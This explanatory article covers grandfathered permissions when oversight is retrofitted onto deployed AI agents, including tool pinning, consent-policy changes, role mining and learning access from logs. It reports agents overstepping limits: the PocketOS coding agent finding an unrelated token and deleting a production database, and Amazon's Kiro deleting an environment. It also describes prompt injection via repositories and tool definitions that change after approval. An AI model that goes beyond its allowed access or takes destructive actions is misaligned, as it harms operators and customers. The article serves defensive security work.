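# Grandfathering existing permissions when oversight is added to AI systems already in use

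## What grandfathering a permission means, and how AI systems come to hold unreviewed access

Grandfathering means exempting what existed before a certain date from a rule that applies to everything after it. Governments do this when they let an old power plant run under the pollution limits it was built for. Companies do it too, often without using the word, when they add security controls to AI systems already in use. A grandfathered permission is one that a new control accepts because it already existed, without anyone judging whether the system needs it. When the control is added, the systems can already reach mailboxes, customer records, source code and databases. Checking all that access could take weeks, and blocking it would stop the work, so the company may let the control treat existing access as approved.

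The term "grandfathering" comes from American voting laws. Oklahoma's, adopted in 1910, imposed a literacy test but exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866 or was descended from such a voter. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reports that 57 of 55,684 Black Oklahomans met that standard in 1900. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the clause in *Guinn v. United States* (1915) for violating the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting.

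In modern usage, grandfathering still has a cut-off date, which separates what is exempt from what must meet the new rule. For an AI system, that date is usually the day someone turns the control on.

### Permissions, credentials and agents

A permission is an authorisation to perform an action on a resource. Reading a particular mailbox is one permission, and deleting messages from it is another. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) represents a permission as an operation paired with a resource, and distinguishes it from a grant and a credential, which are often confused with it. A grant is the decision that confers permissions. A credential, such as a password or a token, lets a program use them. A token is a string of characters that the program sends with each request to prove that it may make it. One token can carry hundreds of permissions,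 so a company can't tell how many permissions exist by counting its tokens.

Parkinson and colleagues also define an agent's effective authority as everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential it can reach, whether or not anyone meant it to have that credential.

Least privilege is the principle that a system should hold only the permissions its task requires. Any others are excess permissions. The principle is old, but organisations rarely follow it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that the accounts used 1% of the permissions they held. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend least privilege as a way to prepare for a loss of human control over AI systems.

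An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending mail or changing records. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A language model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again until the task is done or a limit stops it.

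Excess permissions are a greater concern when they belong to an agent that works in a loop. A payroll script with permission to delete a database will run for years without deleting it if none of its code does so. An agent with the same permission chooses its actions as it runs, so nobody has a list of them beforehand.

Adding oversight to a system after deployment is called a retrofit. Most oversight of agents will probably be retrofitted for a while, because agents were deployed before the oversight was ready. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST was still collecting comments on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. Retrofits are also awkward to build. Pirch and colleagues describe a family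 of products that run an agent inside a restricted environment without changing its code, on the reasoning that adding security to an existing agent is difficult and error-prone.

"Permission" also has a legal sense, and both technical and legal permissions can be grandfathered. A technical permission determines what an agent can access. Legal permission determines whether a system may stay in use at all, and legislators grant the exemptions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts certain systems that were on the market before its rules applied to them. The two kinds of permission are independent, so revoking a token doesn't change a system's legal standing. A program that screens job applicants could be lawful to use while having far more access than it needs, or unlawful to use even if it has only the access it needs.

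### How agents get access before anyone reviews it

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it run as the person who started it. A coding agent launched from an engineer's terminal can generally open the same files as the engineer and use the credentials stored there. Nobody has to approve the agent's access, because the access rules and logs show only the engineer. NIST treats this as a new case of credential sharing, which security staff have long warned against.

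Amazon had an incident of this sort in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, engineers in the cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. A customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the operator's permissions, and that no second person had to approve the change. Amazon publicly objected, calling the event extremely limited and blaming a misconfigured role, which it said could happen with any developer tool. Its spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected.

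The two versions differ on whether to blame the AI, but they are similar on the access. The agent worked with an engineer's permissions, which were broader than people had thought. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

Agents that run in the background need some other identity, and a convenient choice is a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. Suppose a nightly reporting job has a service account that reads the sales database, and someone builds an agent to answer questions about sales and gives it the same login. If an administrator expanded that account's access three years ago to fix an unrelated problem, the agent gets the extra access too. Security Today's *The Rise Of AI Agents Is Breaking Access Governance* says that companies typically either attach the agent to an existing service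 account or give it its creator's permissions. It gives the example of an agent meant to summarise clinical notes that ends up able to open billing systems. This is a trade-press article and doesn't count cases, but the mechanism is plausible because setting up a purpose-built account means making a request and waiting, while the existing login already works.

An OAuth grant is a stored consent that lets one application act in another on behalf of a user or organisation. It is created when someone clicks "Allow" on a screen listing what, for example, a calendar app or sales tool could do with their account. The grant often remains in force after the original need for it has passed. If the vendor later builds an agent into the same application, the old grant can cover the agent too, provided the agent stays within the scopes originally approved. The person who clicked "Allow" approved the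 product as it was before the agent was added, and perhaps only for themselves.

AI agents also gain access through the tools they connect to. Many agents discover and call outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP server that provides the tools holds its own credential, and the agent can do whatever that credential allows. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a user who connects a coding assistant to GitHub, the code-hosting site, using an older type of token that carries GitHub's general repository scope. The assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and they work in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. An attacker can exploit the extra access by planting instructions in a public repository that steer the agent into copying out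 private ones, and researchers have reported an attack of this kind.

Add-ons also tend to go unreviewed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, observes that teams give agent skills (packaged instructions for a task) production database credentials because the skill "just formats a ticket", though no team would knowingly run an unreviewed software package with that access. A tool that was harmless when it was connected can also change later. Some controls therefore pin tools, storing a fingerprint of each one to detect changes.

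Saved approvals work differently from the rest because they remove a check without widening what the agent can reach. Many agents ask before they act and offer some version of "always allow" next to "yes". A user who chooses it is answering about one command, but the setting removes the chance to refuse every later command that fits the same pattern. The first answer may also have involved little judgement. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Some of those users must have been correctly approving sensible requests, but a control that imports these settings has no way to separate considered approvals from those given out of fatigue.

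### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS and its hosting provider, Railway, have both published accounts of the incident, so it is unusually easy to trace where the agent's access came from.

The first account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, the copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It looked for another, found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the job, and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database.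 The backups that Railway kept with the volume seemed to be lost too.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and agrees on how the deletion happened. The token was account-scoped, the broadest kind Railway issues, so it gave access to everything in every workspace on the account. Because the token was valid, Railway's API ran the agent's deletion request immediately, as it would have for a deployment script.

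Crane had created the token himself to add and remove custom web domains, the only use anyone had approved. It could also delete the database, though he writes that nobody at PocketOS knew it could delete anything. Nobody had approved the token for the agent.

The accounts disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed, since users could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. By his own description, however, these options limit only where a token works. He attributes granular permissions only to OAuth, which Railway designed for third-party apps. He doesn't list a token that could only manage domains, which is what least privilege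 called for. A token limited to the production project would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but might well have allowed the same volume to be deleted.

They also give different impressions of the damage. Crane was writing roughly 30 hours after the deletion, while customers were running on a three-month-old backup. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), likewise lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back.

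Crane emphasizes a "confession" in which the agent, when he asked, listed the safety rules it had broken. A model will produce an explanation on request, so the text is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did. It does show that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not stop it. Crane sensibly concludes that enforcement belongs in the token system and the programming interface.

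Afterwards Railway (2026) changed its interface so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they already did when deleted through its dashboard. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each new token clearer. These changes limit the damage from a bad deletion. Abdelwahab's post announces no review of the account-scoped tokens that customers already had on their machines, so those tokens seem to have been grandfathered.

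### Four choices on the day a control goes live

If PocketOS had installed a new access control the week before, someone would have had to decide what to do about that token. The same decision is easier to examine at a larger scale, so the next example uses an invented company and invented figures.

The company runs 200 agents that together hold 10,000 permissions, an average of 50 each. It installs a permission gateway, a checkpoint that every agent's request must pass through and that can allow, refuse or record it. In an ordinary week the agents use 2,500 of the permissions. They need another 500 only occasionally, for closing the yearly accounts or restoring a backup. The remaining 7,000 are excess, but the company doesn't know which ones they are. Its two full-time reviewers work a combined 80 hours a week and need five minutes per permission, so reviewing all 10,000 takes 833 hours,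 or about ten and a half weeks.

| Choice on day one | Interrupted work | Unreviewed access |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | None | All 10,000 permissions, indefinitely |
| Accept until a sunset date, here 90 days away | None before day 90; then whatever nobody has renewed stops working | All 10,000 at first, falling as the reviewers work, none after day 90 |
| Review before accepting | Each agent waits its turn, the last for ten and a half weeks | None, so long as waiting agents stay switched off |
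| Revoke everything, restore on request | 2,500 needed permissions fail in the first week and up to 500 more at odd times later | None at first; afterwards it depends on how carefully people handle the requests |

One way to compare the rows is to count permission-days, where one permission-day is one unreviewed permission in force for one day. Accepting everything produces 3.65 million of them in the first year. Setting a sunset date produces about 365,000, a tenth as many, if reviewers start at once and work steadily, and it interrupts nothing the agents need if the reviewers judge correctly. They would finish around day 73, 17 days before the date. If they start a month late, they miss the date, and the company must either cut off access that nobody has reviewed or move the date, and moving it a few times has much the same effect as accepting everything.

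Reviewing permissions before accepting them is the strictest option if the agents stop until they are reviewed, but few companies would switch off 200 working agents for an average of five weeks. Letting the agents keep running outside the gateway until their review produces the same 365,000 permission-days as the sunset date, without the gateway's records. A company that can't tolerate the interruption would do better to accept the access openly and set an end date for it.

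Revoking every permission means nobody has to examine the 7,000 excess ones, because no agent asks for them back. The reviewers handle 3,000 requests in 250 hours, less than a third of the time the full review takes. But 2,500 of those requests arrive in the first week, and they make up more than two and a half weeks' work. With that backlog and managers asking when things will run again, people approve requests without checking them properly. Parkinson and colleagues expect users in this position to approve broad increases just to make progress. The 500 rare permissions cause worse problems, because the tasks that need them fail at year's end or in the middle of restoring a backup.

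An agent that is denied access may look for another way to get it. The PocketOS deletion began when a credential didn't work and the agent searched for one that did. If a company revokes 10,000 permissions at the gateway but leaves old tokens in files, it could trigger the same kind of search many times, and requests made directly with those tokens bypass the gateway.

The company doesn't have to make the same choice for all 10,000 permissions. It could revoke every permission to delete production data on the first day, let the read-only ones continue for 90 days, and have reviewers start with the rest. At PocketOS, a token meant for web domains could also delete volumes, and revoking that permission would have interrupted no work.

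## Trust on first use: accepting what is there and watching for change

A company that lets a new control accept existing access can still have the control raise an alarm if that access changes. Security engineers call this trust on first use. The control accepts whatever is there at first contact, pins it by storing a fingerprint, and flags only later differences. Most of what people know about the method comes from SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers that has used it for about thirty years.

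### The procedure in SSH

SSH, short for Secure Shell, lets someone log in to a distant computer over a network where others may be listening. One danger is connecting to an impostor and typing a password into it. Each SSH server therefore has a host key, which it uses to prove its identity, and the user's software (the client) has to know that key already to check the proof. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, the internet standard for the design, describe two ways for it to know. An authority can certify every server's key, or the client can keep its own list of servers and keys. The second way needs no authority, but somebody still has to get the first key onto the list safely. The standard permits a shortcut:

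1. At first contact, the client has no key on file for the server. It shows the user a fingerprint of the key it has just received, a string of characters computed from the key, and asks whether to connect.
2. If the user agrees, the client stores the key next to the server's name.
3. At every later connection, the client compares the key it receives with the stored one. If they match, it connects without asking.
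4. If they differ, it warns the user that the key has changed.

Before answering the first question, the user should get the fingerprint through another channel, such as the server's administrator, and compare it with the one shown. Neef (2022) notes that this isn't always feasible or comfortable. After the warning in the last step, the standard lets the user accept the new key, though some versions of SSH make that harder. In the version described in Red Hat's *Event Sequence of an SSH Connection*, the user has to delete the stored key before connecting again.

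A match shows that the server has the same key as last time, but not that it was the right server. If an impostor answered the first connection, the client stores the impostor's key and raises no alarm for as long as the impostor keeps answering. When the real server answers, the client warns the user because that server's key differs from the stored one.

spinellis.gr's *Why Key Fingerprints are Important* gives a first-hand example of a bad first contact. The writer, who admits to seldom checking fingerprints, misspelled the address of a SourceForge machine, reached some other server and typed "yes" at the question. The client stored that server's key and asked for a password. Every later comparison would have confirmed, correctly, that this was the same wrong server.

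### The same procedure for an agent's tools

An agent that uses MCP gets a list of available tools from each server. Each tool's definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema for its inputs. The model reads these definitions to decide which tool to call and what to send it, so a description works partly as an instruction and can influence the model even if the agent never calls the tool.

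Pinning a tool closely follows the SSH steps. *Tool-Level Quarantine* documents these steps for MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and servers. When a server reports its tools, MCPProxy computes a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema. A hash is a short string that changes if even one character of the input changes. If the hash matches the one someone approved earlier, the agent can use the tool. If it differs, or if nobody has ever approved the tool, MCPProxy holds the tool back.

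*We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes mcp-context-protector, a similar program built by the security firm Trail of Bits. The program is a wrapper that all messages between the agent and the server pass through. When a user first installs it for a server, it blocks everything, so the agent can't call the tools or see their descriptions until the user has reviewed the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions and confirmed that they trust the server. The wrapper then saves this configuration and lets the agent work normally. If a tool is later added or changed, the wrapper blocks that tool, and if the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. In both cases, the block lasts until the user approves the new text.

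Trail of Bits calls this trust on first use, but it requires more of the user at first contact than SSH does. Its effectiveness depends on how carefully the user reads. If a company puts the wrapper around a server that its agents have used for months, and somebody approves the whole configuration at a glance, the company has grandfathered the server's tools even though it has a record of an approval.

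SSH's designers also described an alternative in which an authority vouches for each key. *ETDI* (2025) proposes a similar approach for MCP, in which providers sign their tool definitions and clients can check who issued them. Trail of Bits thinks this could become a robust solution if developers adopted it widely, but notes that it needs a system for managing signing keys, which MCP servers don't need today. *ETDI* also describes clients that tie an approval to a tool's name rather than its content, so the approval still applies after the content changes.

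### What a fingerprint of the definition misses

A hash can reveal changes only in the text used to compute it. MCPProxy hashes a tool's name, description and input schema. An MCP tool definition can also include an output schema and annotations about how the tool behaves, and a change to either would not change the hash.

The larger gap is that the program behind a tool's definition can change while the definition stays the same. For example, a tool that looks up exchange rates could switch to a worse source of data or start keeping a copy of every request. The company can pin the program file as well if the server runs on its own machine, but not if it runs on a vendor's machine, because the client then has no access to the program.

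*ProbeID* (2026) tested tools on 16 MCP servers by repeatedly sending them the same requests for up to 77 days. From day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave answers that differed from their original ones, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Some of the change was to be expected, since one of the seven tools reports current conditions. Another, which makes recommendations about Amazon's cloud services, moved further from its original answers over time. Different answers don't prove that something is wrong with a tool, but an unchanged version number is poor evidence that it still behaves as it did.

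*ProbeID* also tests a way to pin behaviour. The checker sends each tool a set of test requests when the company first admits it, and uses the first two rounds to measure how much the answers normally vary. It later refuses a tool whose answers have moved too far from that reference. In a trial on 16 tasks in which tools changed after approval, the check cut corrupted calls from 93 of 1,476 to 20 of 1,159. It refused only three of seven changes that came through the registry, the directory where developers list their servers. For three of the four it accepted, it had recorded only one test request, which was too little to judge by. A tool that misbehaves from the start would also pass, because its bad answers become the reference.

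Pinning doesn't address excess permissions either. The token at PocketOS could delete volumes from the day Crane created it, so a control that watched for changes would have found nothing wrong. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for deciding at each tool call whether the action, with its inputs, falls within what a person actually delegated. Pinning helps establish which tool the agent is calling, but not whether the call is within that delegation.

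### What MCP requires when a tool changes

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, doesn't require a client to ask the user again when a tool's definition changes. Its section on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a server's list of tools to change over time. It recommends, but doesn't require, that a server that supports change notices send one to subscribed clients, which can then fetch the new list. More importantly, the notice comes from the server, so a compromised server can withhold it.

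The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and it requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But it doesn't require clients to keep a copy or a hash of what the user approved.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the revisions since November 2025, and none of them adds hashing or fresh approval. One revision says servers should return their tools in a consistent order, mainly so that clients can store and reuse the list. This also makes pinning slightly easier, because a client that hashes the whole list is less likely to mistake a reordering for a change. The list can still differ between users whose credentials grant different permissions, so a company can't assume that one pinned list will fit everybody.

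Under the project's separate guidance, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a client that offers one-click installation of a local server must show the user the exact command it's about to run and get explicit approval. The guidance has no equivalent requirement for a tool whose definition changes afterwards.

A proposal called SEP-1766 would add digests (hashes) to the protocol. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004*, a design note for MCP Hangar, a program that monitors MCP traffic. The July revisions don't include it. For now, whether anyone hears about a changed tool depends on the client or wrapper the company uses. In an interview for *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026), Dan Graves of the security company WitnessAI describes the usual practice as "approve once, assume forever". WitnessAI has an interest in the problem, but the specification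 does allow that practice.

### Pinning a tool that is already in use

An SSH client normally stores a server's key when it first connects. When a company adds pinning to agents that have been running for a year, the control first records a tool long after the tool's first use. Anything that went wrong in between becomes part of the baseline, the recorded state that the control treats as approved.

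A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let p be the chance that a tool is bad when the company installs it, and q the chance that it turns bad during any one session. A session here is one stretch of work by an agent, since the protocol itself no longer has sessions. After m sessions the tool is still good only if it was good at the start and stayed good every time, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − q)^m. So if the company adds pinning after m sessions, the chance that it pins a bad tool is:

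1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^m

Pinning from installation holds the risk at p, provided that it stops every later bad change. With assumed values of 2% for p and 0.1% for q, the risk grows like this:

| Sessions before pinning | Chance that the pinned tool is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 300 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 64% |

A company that pins 50 such tools after 300 sessions each should expect about 14 bad ones in its baseline, compared with one if it had pinned them at installation. If a vendor later repairs one of the 14 definitions, the control will flag the repair as a suspicious change, just as an SSH client that has stored an impostor's key warns the user when it reaches the real server.

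The result depends heavily on q. If q is 0.01% per session, the risk after 300 sessions is 5% instead of 27%. Good measurements of q don't seem to exist. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days, but a live tool can change while its published description stays the same. Even a measured rate of change in live tools would only give an upper bound on q, because most changes are presumably harmless. The formula also assumes that a tool that turns bad stays bad and that nobody notices, so it overstates the risk wherever vendors or users catch problems themselves.

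The calculation can be extended to cover imperfect pinning. Let s be the share of bad changes that get through, either because they don't show in the definition or because someone approves them anyway. The probability that a tool pinned at installation is bad after m sessions is then 1 − (1 − p)(1 − sq)^m. After 300 sessions, this is about 16% if half of the bad changes get through. If all of them do, it is 27%, the same as with no pinning.

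A company that pins late can reduce the risk by looking for evidence from before the cut-off date. Old logs may contain earlier definitions, or the vendor may have published a release to compare with. Otherwise, someone has to read each definition as if the tool were new, starting with the tools that can do the most damage. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* finds that reviewing only the tools that have changed often leaves gaps, and recommends tying each approval to the definition's content and also checking every definition.

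### Whether people check

SSH relies on people to check the fingerprint at first contact and to react when the client warns them of a change, but the evidence suggests that they do neither reliably.

*Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) describes a planned experiment on whether people would notice a false fingerprint that closely resembled the real one. It was to take place at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. To get a base rate, Gutmann first asked the support staff how many users had called or emailed over the past several years to verify a server's key after it changed. The staff couldn't recall or find a record of any. Gutmann dropped the experiment because people who don't check a completely different fingerprint can't do any worse with a similar one.

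The inquiry relied on what support staff remembered and did not count how many keys had changed or how many people had seen a warning. It would also have missed users who asked a colleague or gave up on connecting. Even so, if one user in a hundred had made a habit of calling, the staff would probably have remembered some of the calls. Later researchers take the same view, though on little evidence. Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner (2025) write that even knowledgeable SSH users fail to verify fingerprints, and Neef refers to anecdotal evidence that people may accept fraudulent keys or make mistakes when comparing them.

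People may do better with tool definitions than with SSH fingerprints, which are meaningless strings of digits and letters. A tool description is readable, and a control can show the old and new versions side by side. We can't tell from the SSH evidence whether that's enough.

Too many warnings could cancel out the advantage. Trail of Bits expects some vendors to change their tools every time the underlying service changes, and warns that users who see too many alerts may miss a malicious change or stop using the control. Suppose, for illustration, that harmless updates occur in 2% of sessions and malicious ones in 0.1%. Then 20 of every 21 alerts are harmless, and a reviewer who has approved the last 20 has little reason to read the next one closely. Trail of Bits suggests that security engineers review frequently updated servers centrally.

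### Why the method spread anyway

When SSH appeared in 1995, the usual programs for remote login, telnet and rlogin, sent passwords across the network unencrypted, and eavesdroppers collected them in great numbers, as Bortzmeyer (2009) recounts in *RFC 4251*. Even a decade later, there was no widely deployed system for certifying servers' keys. If SSH had required a verified key, many people would probably have kept using telnet. Ylonen and Lonvick give this reason, writing that "no improvement in security is gained if the new solutions are not used". They advised against accepting unverified keys by default, but believed that offering the option made the internet safer overall.

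They were probably right, partly because SSH encrypts a connection even if nobody has checked the key. Someone who only listens learns nothing useful, and an attacker who wants to avoid a warning has to intercept the first connection. But pinning a tool does nothing to limit the harm if the tool was already bad when the company pinned it.

Pinning is still worth having because it guards against later changes. Storing hashes takes very few resources and needs no cooperation from the server. If the company accepts the current definitions as they stand, pinning also interrupts no work on the first day. With pinning in place, an attacker who takes over a tool has to leave its definition alone or get the new one past a reviewer. Any stricter method will also be slow to arrive because there are so many tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created between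 November 2024 and February 2026, and checking all of them centrally would be a very large job.

Ylonen and Lonvick justified accepting the first key in SSH as a temporary help during the transition to a system for certifying keys. They set no date for the transition to end, and twenty years later accepting the first key is still the usual way to use SSH.

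## Copying or learning the approved list from existing access

Pinning can reveal that a tool has changed, but an access control that blocks everything outside an approved list also needs that list on the day it starts. Writing the list by hand would take the weeks of review that the company hoped to avoid, so the company may build it from the access its running systems already have.

A new control can build its approved list from existing access in two ways. It can import every existing grant and apply its rule only to new ones, or it can record which permissions the systems use for a while and approve those. Importing breaks nothing but keeps every excess permission. Learning from use can remove most of the excess, but it also breaks rare tasks that didn't run during the recording period and approves whatever the systems did in that time, including any misuse.

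### Importing existing grants: Salesforce

In an import, the control reads the current grants from the identity system, records them as approved in its baseline, and sends only later requests to an approver. Software platforms do much the same when they tighten a default setting for all customers at once.

Salesforce sells software in which companies keep their sales and customer records. A connected app is an outside program that reaches those records, often through an OAuth grant. Employees could once authorise such an app even if no administrator had installed it for the company. Most of them lost that ability in early September 2025. Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) sets out what would happen to access that already existed:

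| Situation before the change | Result |
|---|---|
| An administrator had installed the app | The app keeps working |
| Nobody had installed the app, but the user had authorised it | The app keeps working for that user, unless it relies on OAuth's "device flow" |
| Nobody had installed the app, the user had authorised it, and it relies on the device flow | Salesforce blocks it |
| Nobody had installed the app, and the user had never authorised it | Salesforce blocks it, unless the user holds one of two special permissions |

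Salesforce left most existing consents in place, but not those for uninstalled apps that use the device flow. That flow suits equipment without a keyboard. The program displays a short code, and the user approves the program by typing the code into a browser on another machine. A fraudster on the phone can persuade an employee to enter a code from the fraudster's own program.

Salesforce gives no reason for the exception in its notice, but the timing suggests one. *Salesforce hardens connected apps security amid social engineering attacks*, from Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates the announcement to 18 August 2025, during a social engineering campaign that reportedly targeted Adidas, Chanel, Google and Workday. WorkSpan's *Salesforce Connected App Usage Restrictions*, a help page from a vendor whose app the rule affected, also gives social engineering as a reason for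 the change.

In the same month, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The theft became public only after 18 August, so it probably didn't prompt the restriction, but it does illustrate the weakness of exempting old consents. Drift's customers had granted that access earlier, and a rule aimed at new authorisations does little about a stolen token that is already valid.

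Salesforce left the review of old grants to each customer. It advised administrators to open a page that lists the apps in use, how many users each has, and whether it is installed. They were to install the apps they trusted and block the rest, which immediately ends all their active sessions. But if an administrator did nothing, the old access remained, and an administrator in a hurry could install every app on the page, making them all look approved although nobody had evaluated them.

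The two special permissions in the table let trusted staff bypass the restriction, and Salesforce warns that granting them freely could defeat the restriction's purpose. The company has since set another cut-off with its Spring '26 release. As of that release, according to Salesforce's *Connected Apps*, customers can't normally create new connected apps but can keep using existing ones.

### Importing existing grants: Microsoft

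Microsoft tightened a similar default in stages. In Microsoft 365, employees could let an outside app read their files or mail, a step called user consent. Under the new default, an administrator has to consent for them.

Microsoft (2025) announced the change for files and sites in June 2025 and planned to finish it by August. The notice doesn't mention consents users had already given. Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy now blocks 20 additional permissions* reports that the policy took effect in mid-August with four blocked permissions and that Microsoft then added 20 more, covering Exchange mail and Teams.

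For that larger group, Microsoft did state in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) that users who had already consented to an app "can continue to use it without interruption". New users of the same app need an administrator's approval, and so does an app that asks for new or broader permissions. Microsoft (2026) repeated the exemption when it added eight permissions for contacts, tasks and people from June 2026.

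The exemption depends on when each person connected the app, so an administrator can refuse an app to one employee while others keep using it. Suppose 40 employees connected a meeting-notes app to their mail before the change. All 40 keep the connection. The forty-first has to ask, and the administrator decides the app is unsafe and refuses. The other 40 can still use it until the administrator also removes their consents.

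Microsoft's condition about broader permissions works as a change trigger, an event that ends an exemption and requires fresh approval. It applies only when an app requests broader permissions, so a vendor could build an agent into the app that uses the existing permissions without triggering a new approval.

Some of the exempted consents may not last, either. A reader commenting on Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites and Files* (2025) warned that users who had to consent again, for example after a token expired, would need an administrator's approval. An expired token doesn't normally erase the consent behind it, so users may have to consent again less often than the comment implies. When they do, the exemption ends without anyone having planned it, probably while someone is trying to work.

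Microsoft also left out whole organisations. All three changes apply only to customers that use the consent policy Microsoft manages, and those with their own policy keep it. Some of these customers already had stricter rules, but others may have chosen looser ones, which the new default did not tighten.

A company that imports grants into its own control can avoid one of these problems with little effort by marking each entry as "imported" or "reviewed" and recording the date. Without the mark, an auditor who opens the baseline two years later will find 10,000 approved permissions and have no way to tell that most were never reviewed.

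### Deriving roles from what systems already hold

A list of 10,000 separate permissions is hard to check, so a company may compress it during import through role mining, which uses algorithms to derive roles from existing assignments. A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "invoice clerk". The algorithm starts with a table that has a row for each user or agent, a column for each permission, and a mark for each permission held. It then searches for a set of roles that accounts for the marks. The basic form of the problem, which Vaidya, Atluri and Guo defined in 2007, is to find the fewest roles that reproduce the table exactly.

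An exact copy of the permissions table keeps every mistake in it. Suppose 20 customer-support agents hold the same six permissions, and two of them can also issue refunds. An algorithm that must match the table exactly will create an extra role for those two. An algorithm that allows some mismatch may drop the refund permission as an error. That would be correct if the permission was left over from a test and wrong if those two agents handle refunds, but the table doesn't show which is the case.

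Molloy and colleagues addressed this problem in *Mining Roles with Noisy Data* (2010), noting that most role-mining methods assumed clean input. They proposed removing suspected errors before deriving the roles. In their experiments, the resulting roles were closer to those derived from error-free data than roles mined directly from the faulty table were.

The method looks for marks that don't fit the general pattern, so it helps with stray permissions but not with shared ones. If the company created all 20 support agents from a template that could delete customer records, that permission fits the pattern. The algorithm will make it part of the "support agent" role, and every support agent the company adds later will get it. Such errors are probably more common among agents than among employees, because a company can copy an agent's configuration in seconds.

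### Learning the list from use

Role mining and imports both start from what systems are allowed to do. A control can instead start from what they actually do. SELinux, an access-control system built into Linux, has supported a version of this for more than twenty years. It has a policy that lists what each program may do and refuses everything else. When a program needs something the policy lacks, an administrator can let SELinux learn it:

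1. **Observation.** The administrator puts the program into permissive mode. SELinux checks each action against the policy and logs the ones it would have refused, but lets them go ahead.
2. **Generation.** A tool called audit2allow turns the log entries into rules that would allow those actions.
3. **Trial.** The administrator loads the new rules and leaves the program in permissive mode. Any further violations appear in the log without stopping anything.
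4. **Enforcement.** The administrator switches to enforcing mode, and SELinux refuses whatever the rules don't allow.

The audit2allow manual advises care with the rules the tool generates, because they can be too broad. The tool can detect that a program tried to read a file, but not whether the program should be allowed to. The administrator is supposed to decide that before the rules are enforced, and if nobody does, the learned rules are grandfathered permissions too.

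Cloud providers offer similar tools. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer can draft a policy from up to 90 days of activity logs. Microsoft sold a service for finding overly broad permissions across the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, but ended support for it in September 2025 (Miller, 2023, *Entra Permissions Management*, as later updated).

Log-only trials are also common for other kinds of rules. In its December 2026 product news, Microsoft (2026) describes an AI agent that recommends stricter sign-in rules for powerful accounts. The rules start in "report-only mode", so administrators can see whom the rules would lock out. One of the agent's recommendations excludes emergency-access accounts from the start. This is sensible because a company hopes never to use those accounts, so a log of recent activity would be a poor guide to whether it needs them.

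A log-only trial can reveal a mistake in the approved list only if the affected task runs during the trial, so it effectively extends the observation period. The trial also has to end. A company that stays in log-only mode because the log still shows violations has accepted all existing access, regardless of what is on its approved list.

### Needed access that nobody used during the window

The observation period, or window, misses any permission that the systems need but don't happen to use. The chance of this is easy to calculate if use is random. Let λ be the average number of uses per year and W the length of the window in years. Divide the window into n short intervals. The chance of a use in any one of them is about λW/n, so the chance of no use in all n is (1 − λW/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches:

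e^(−λW)

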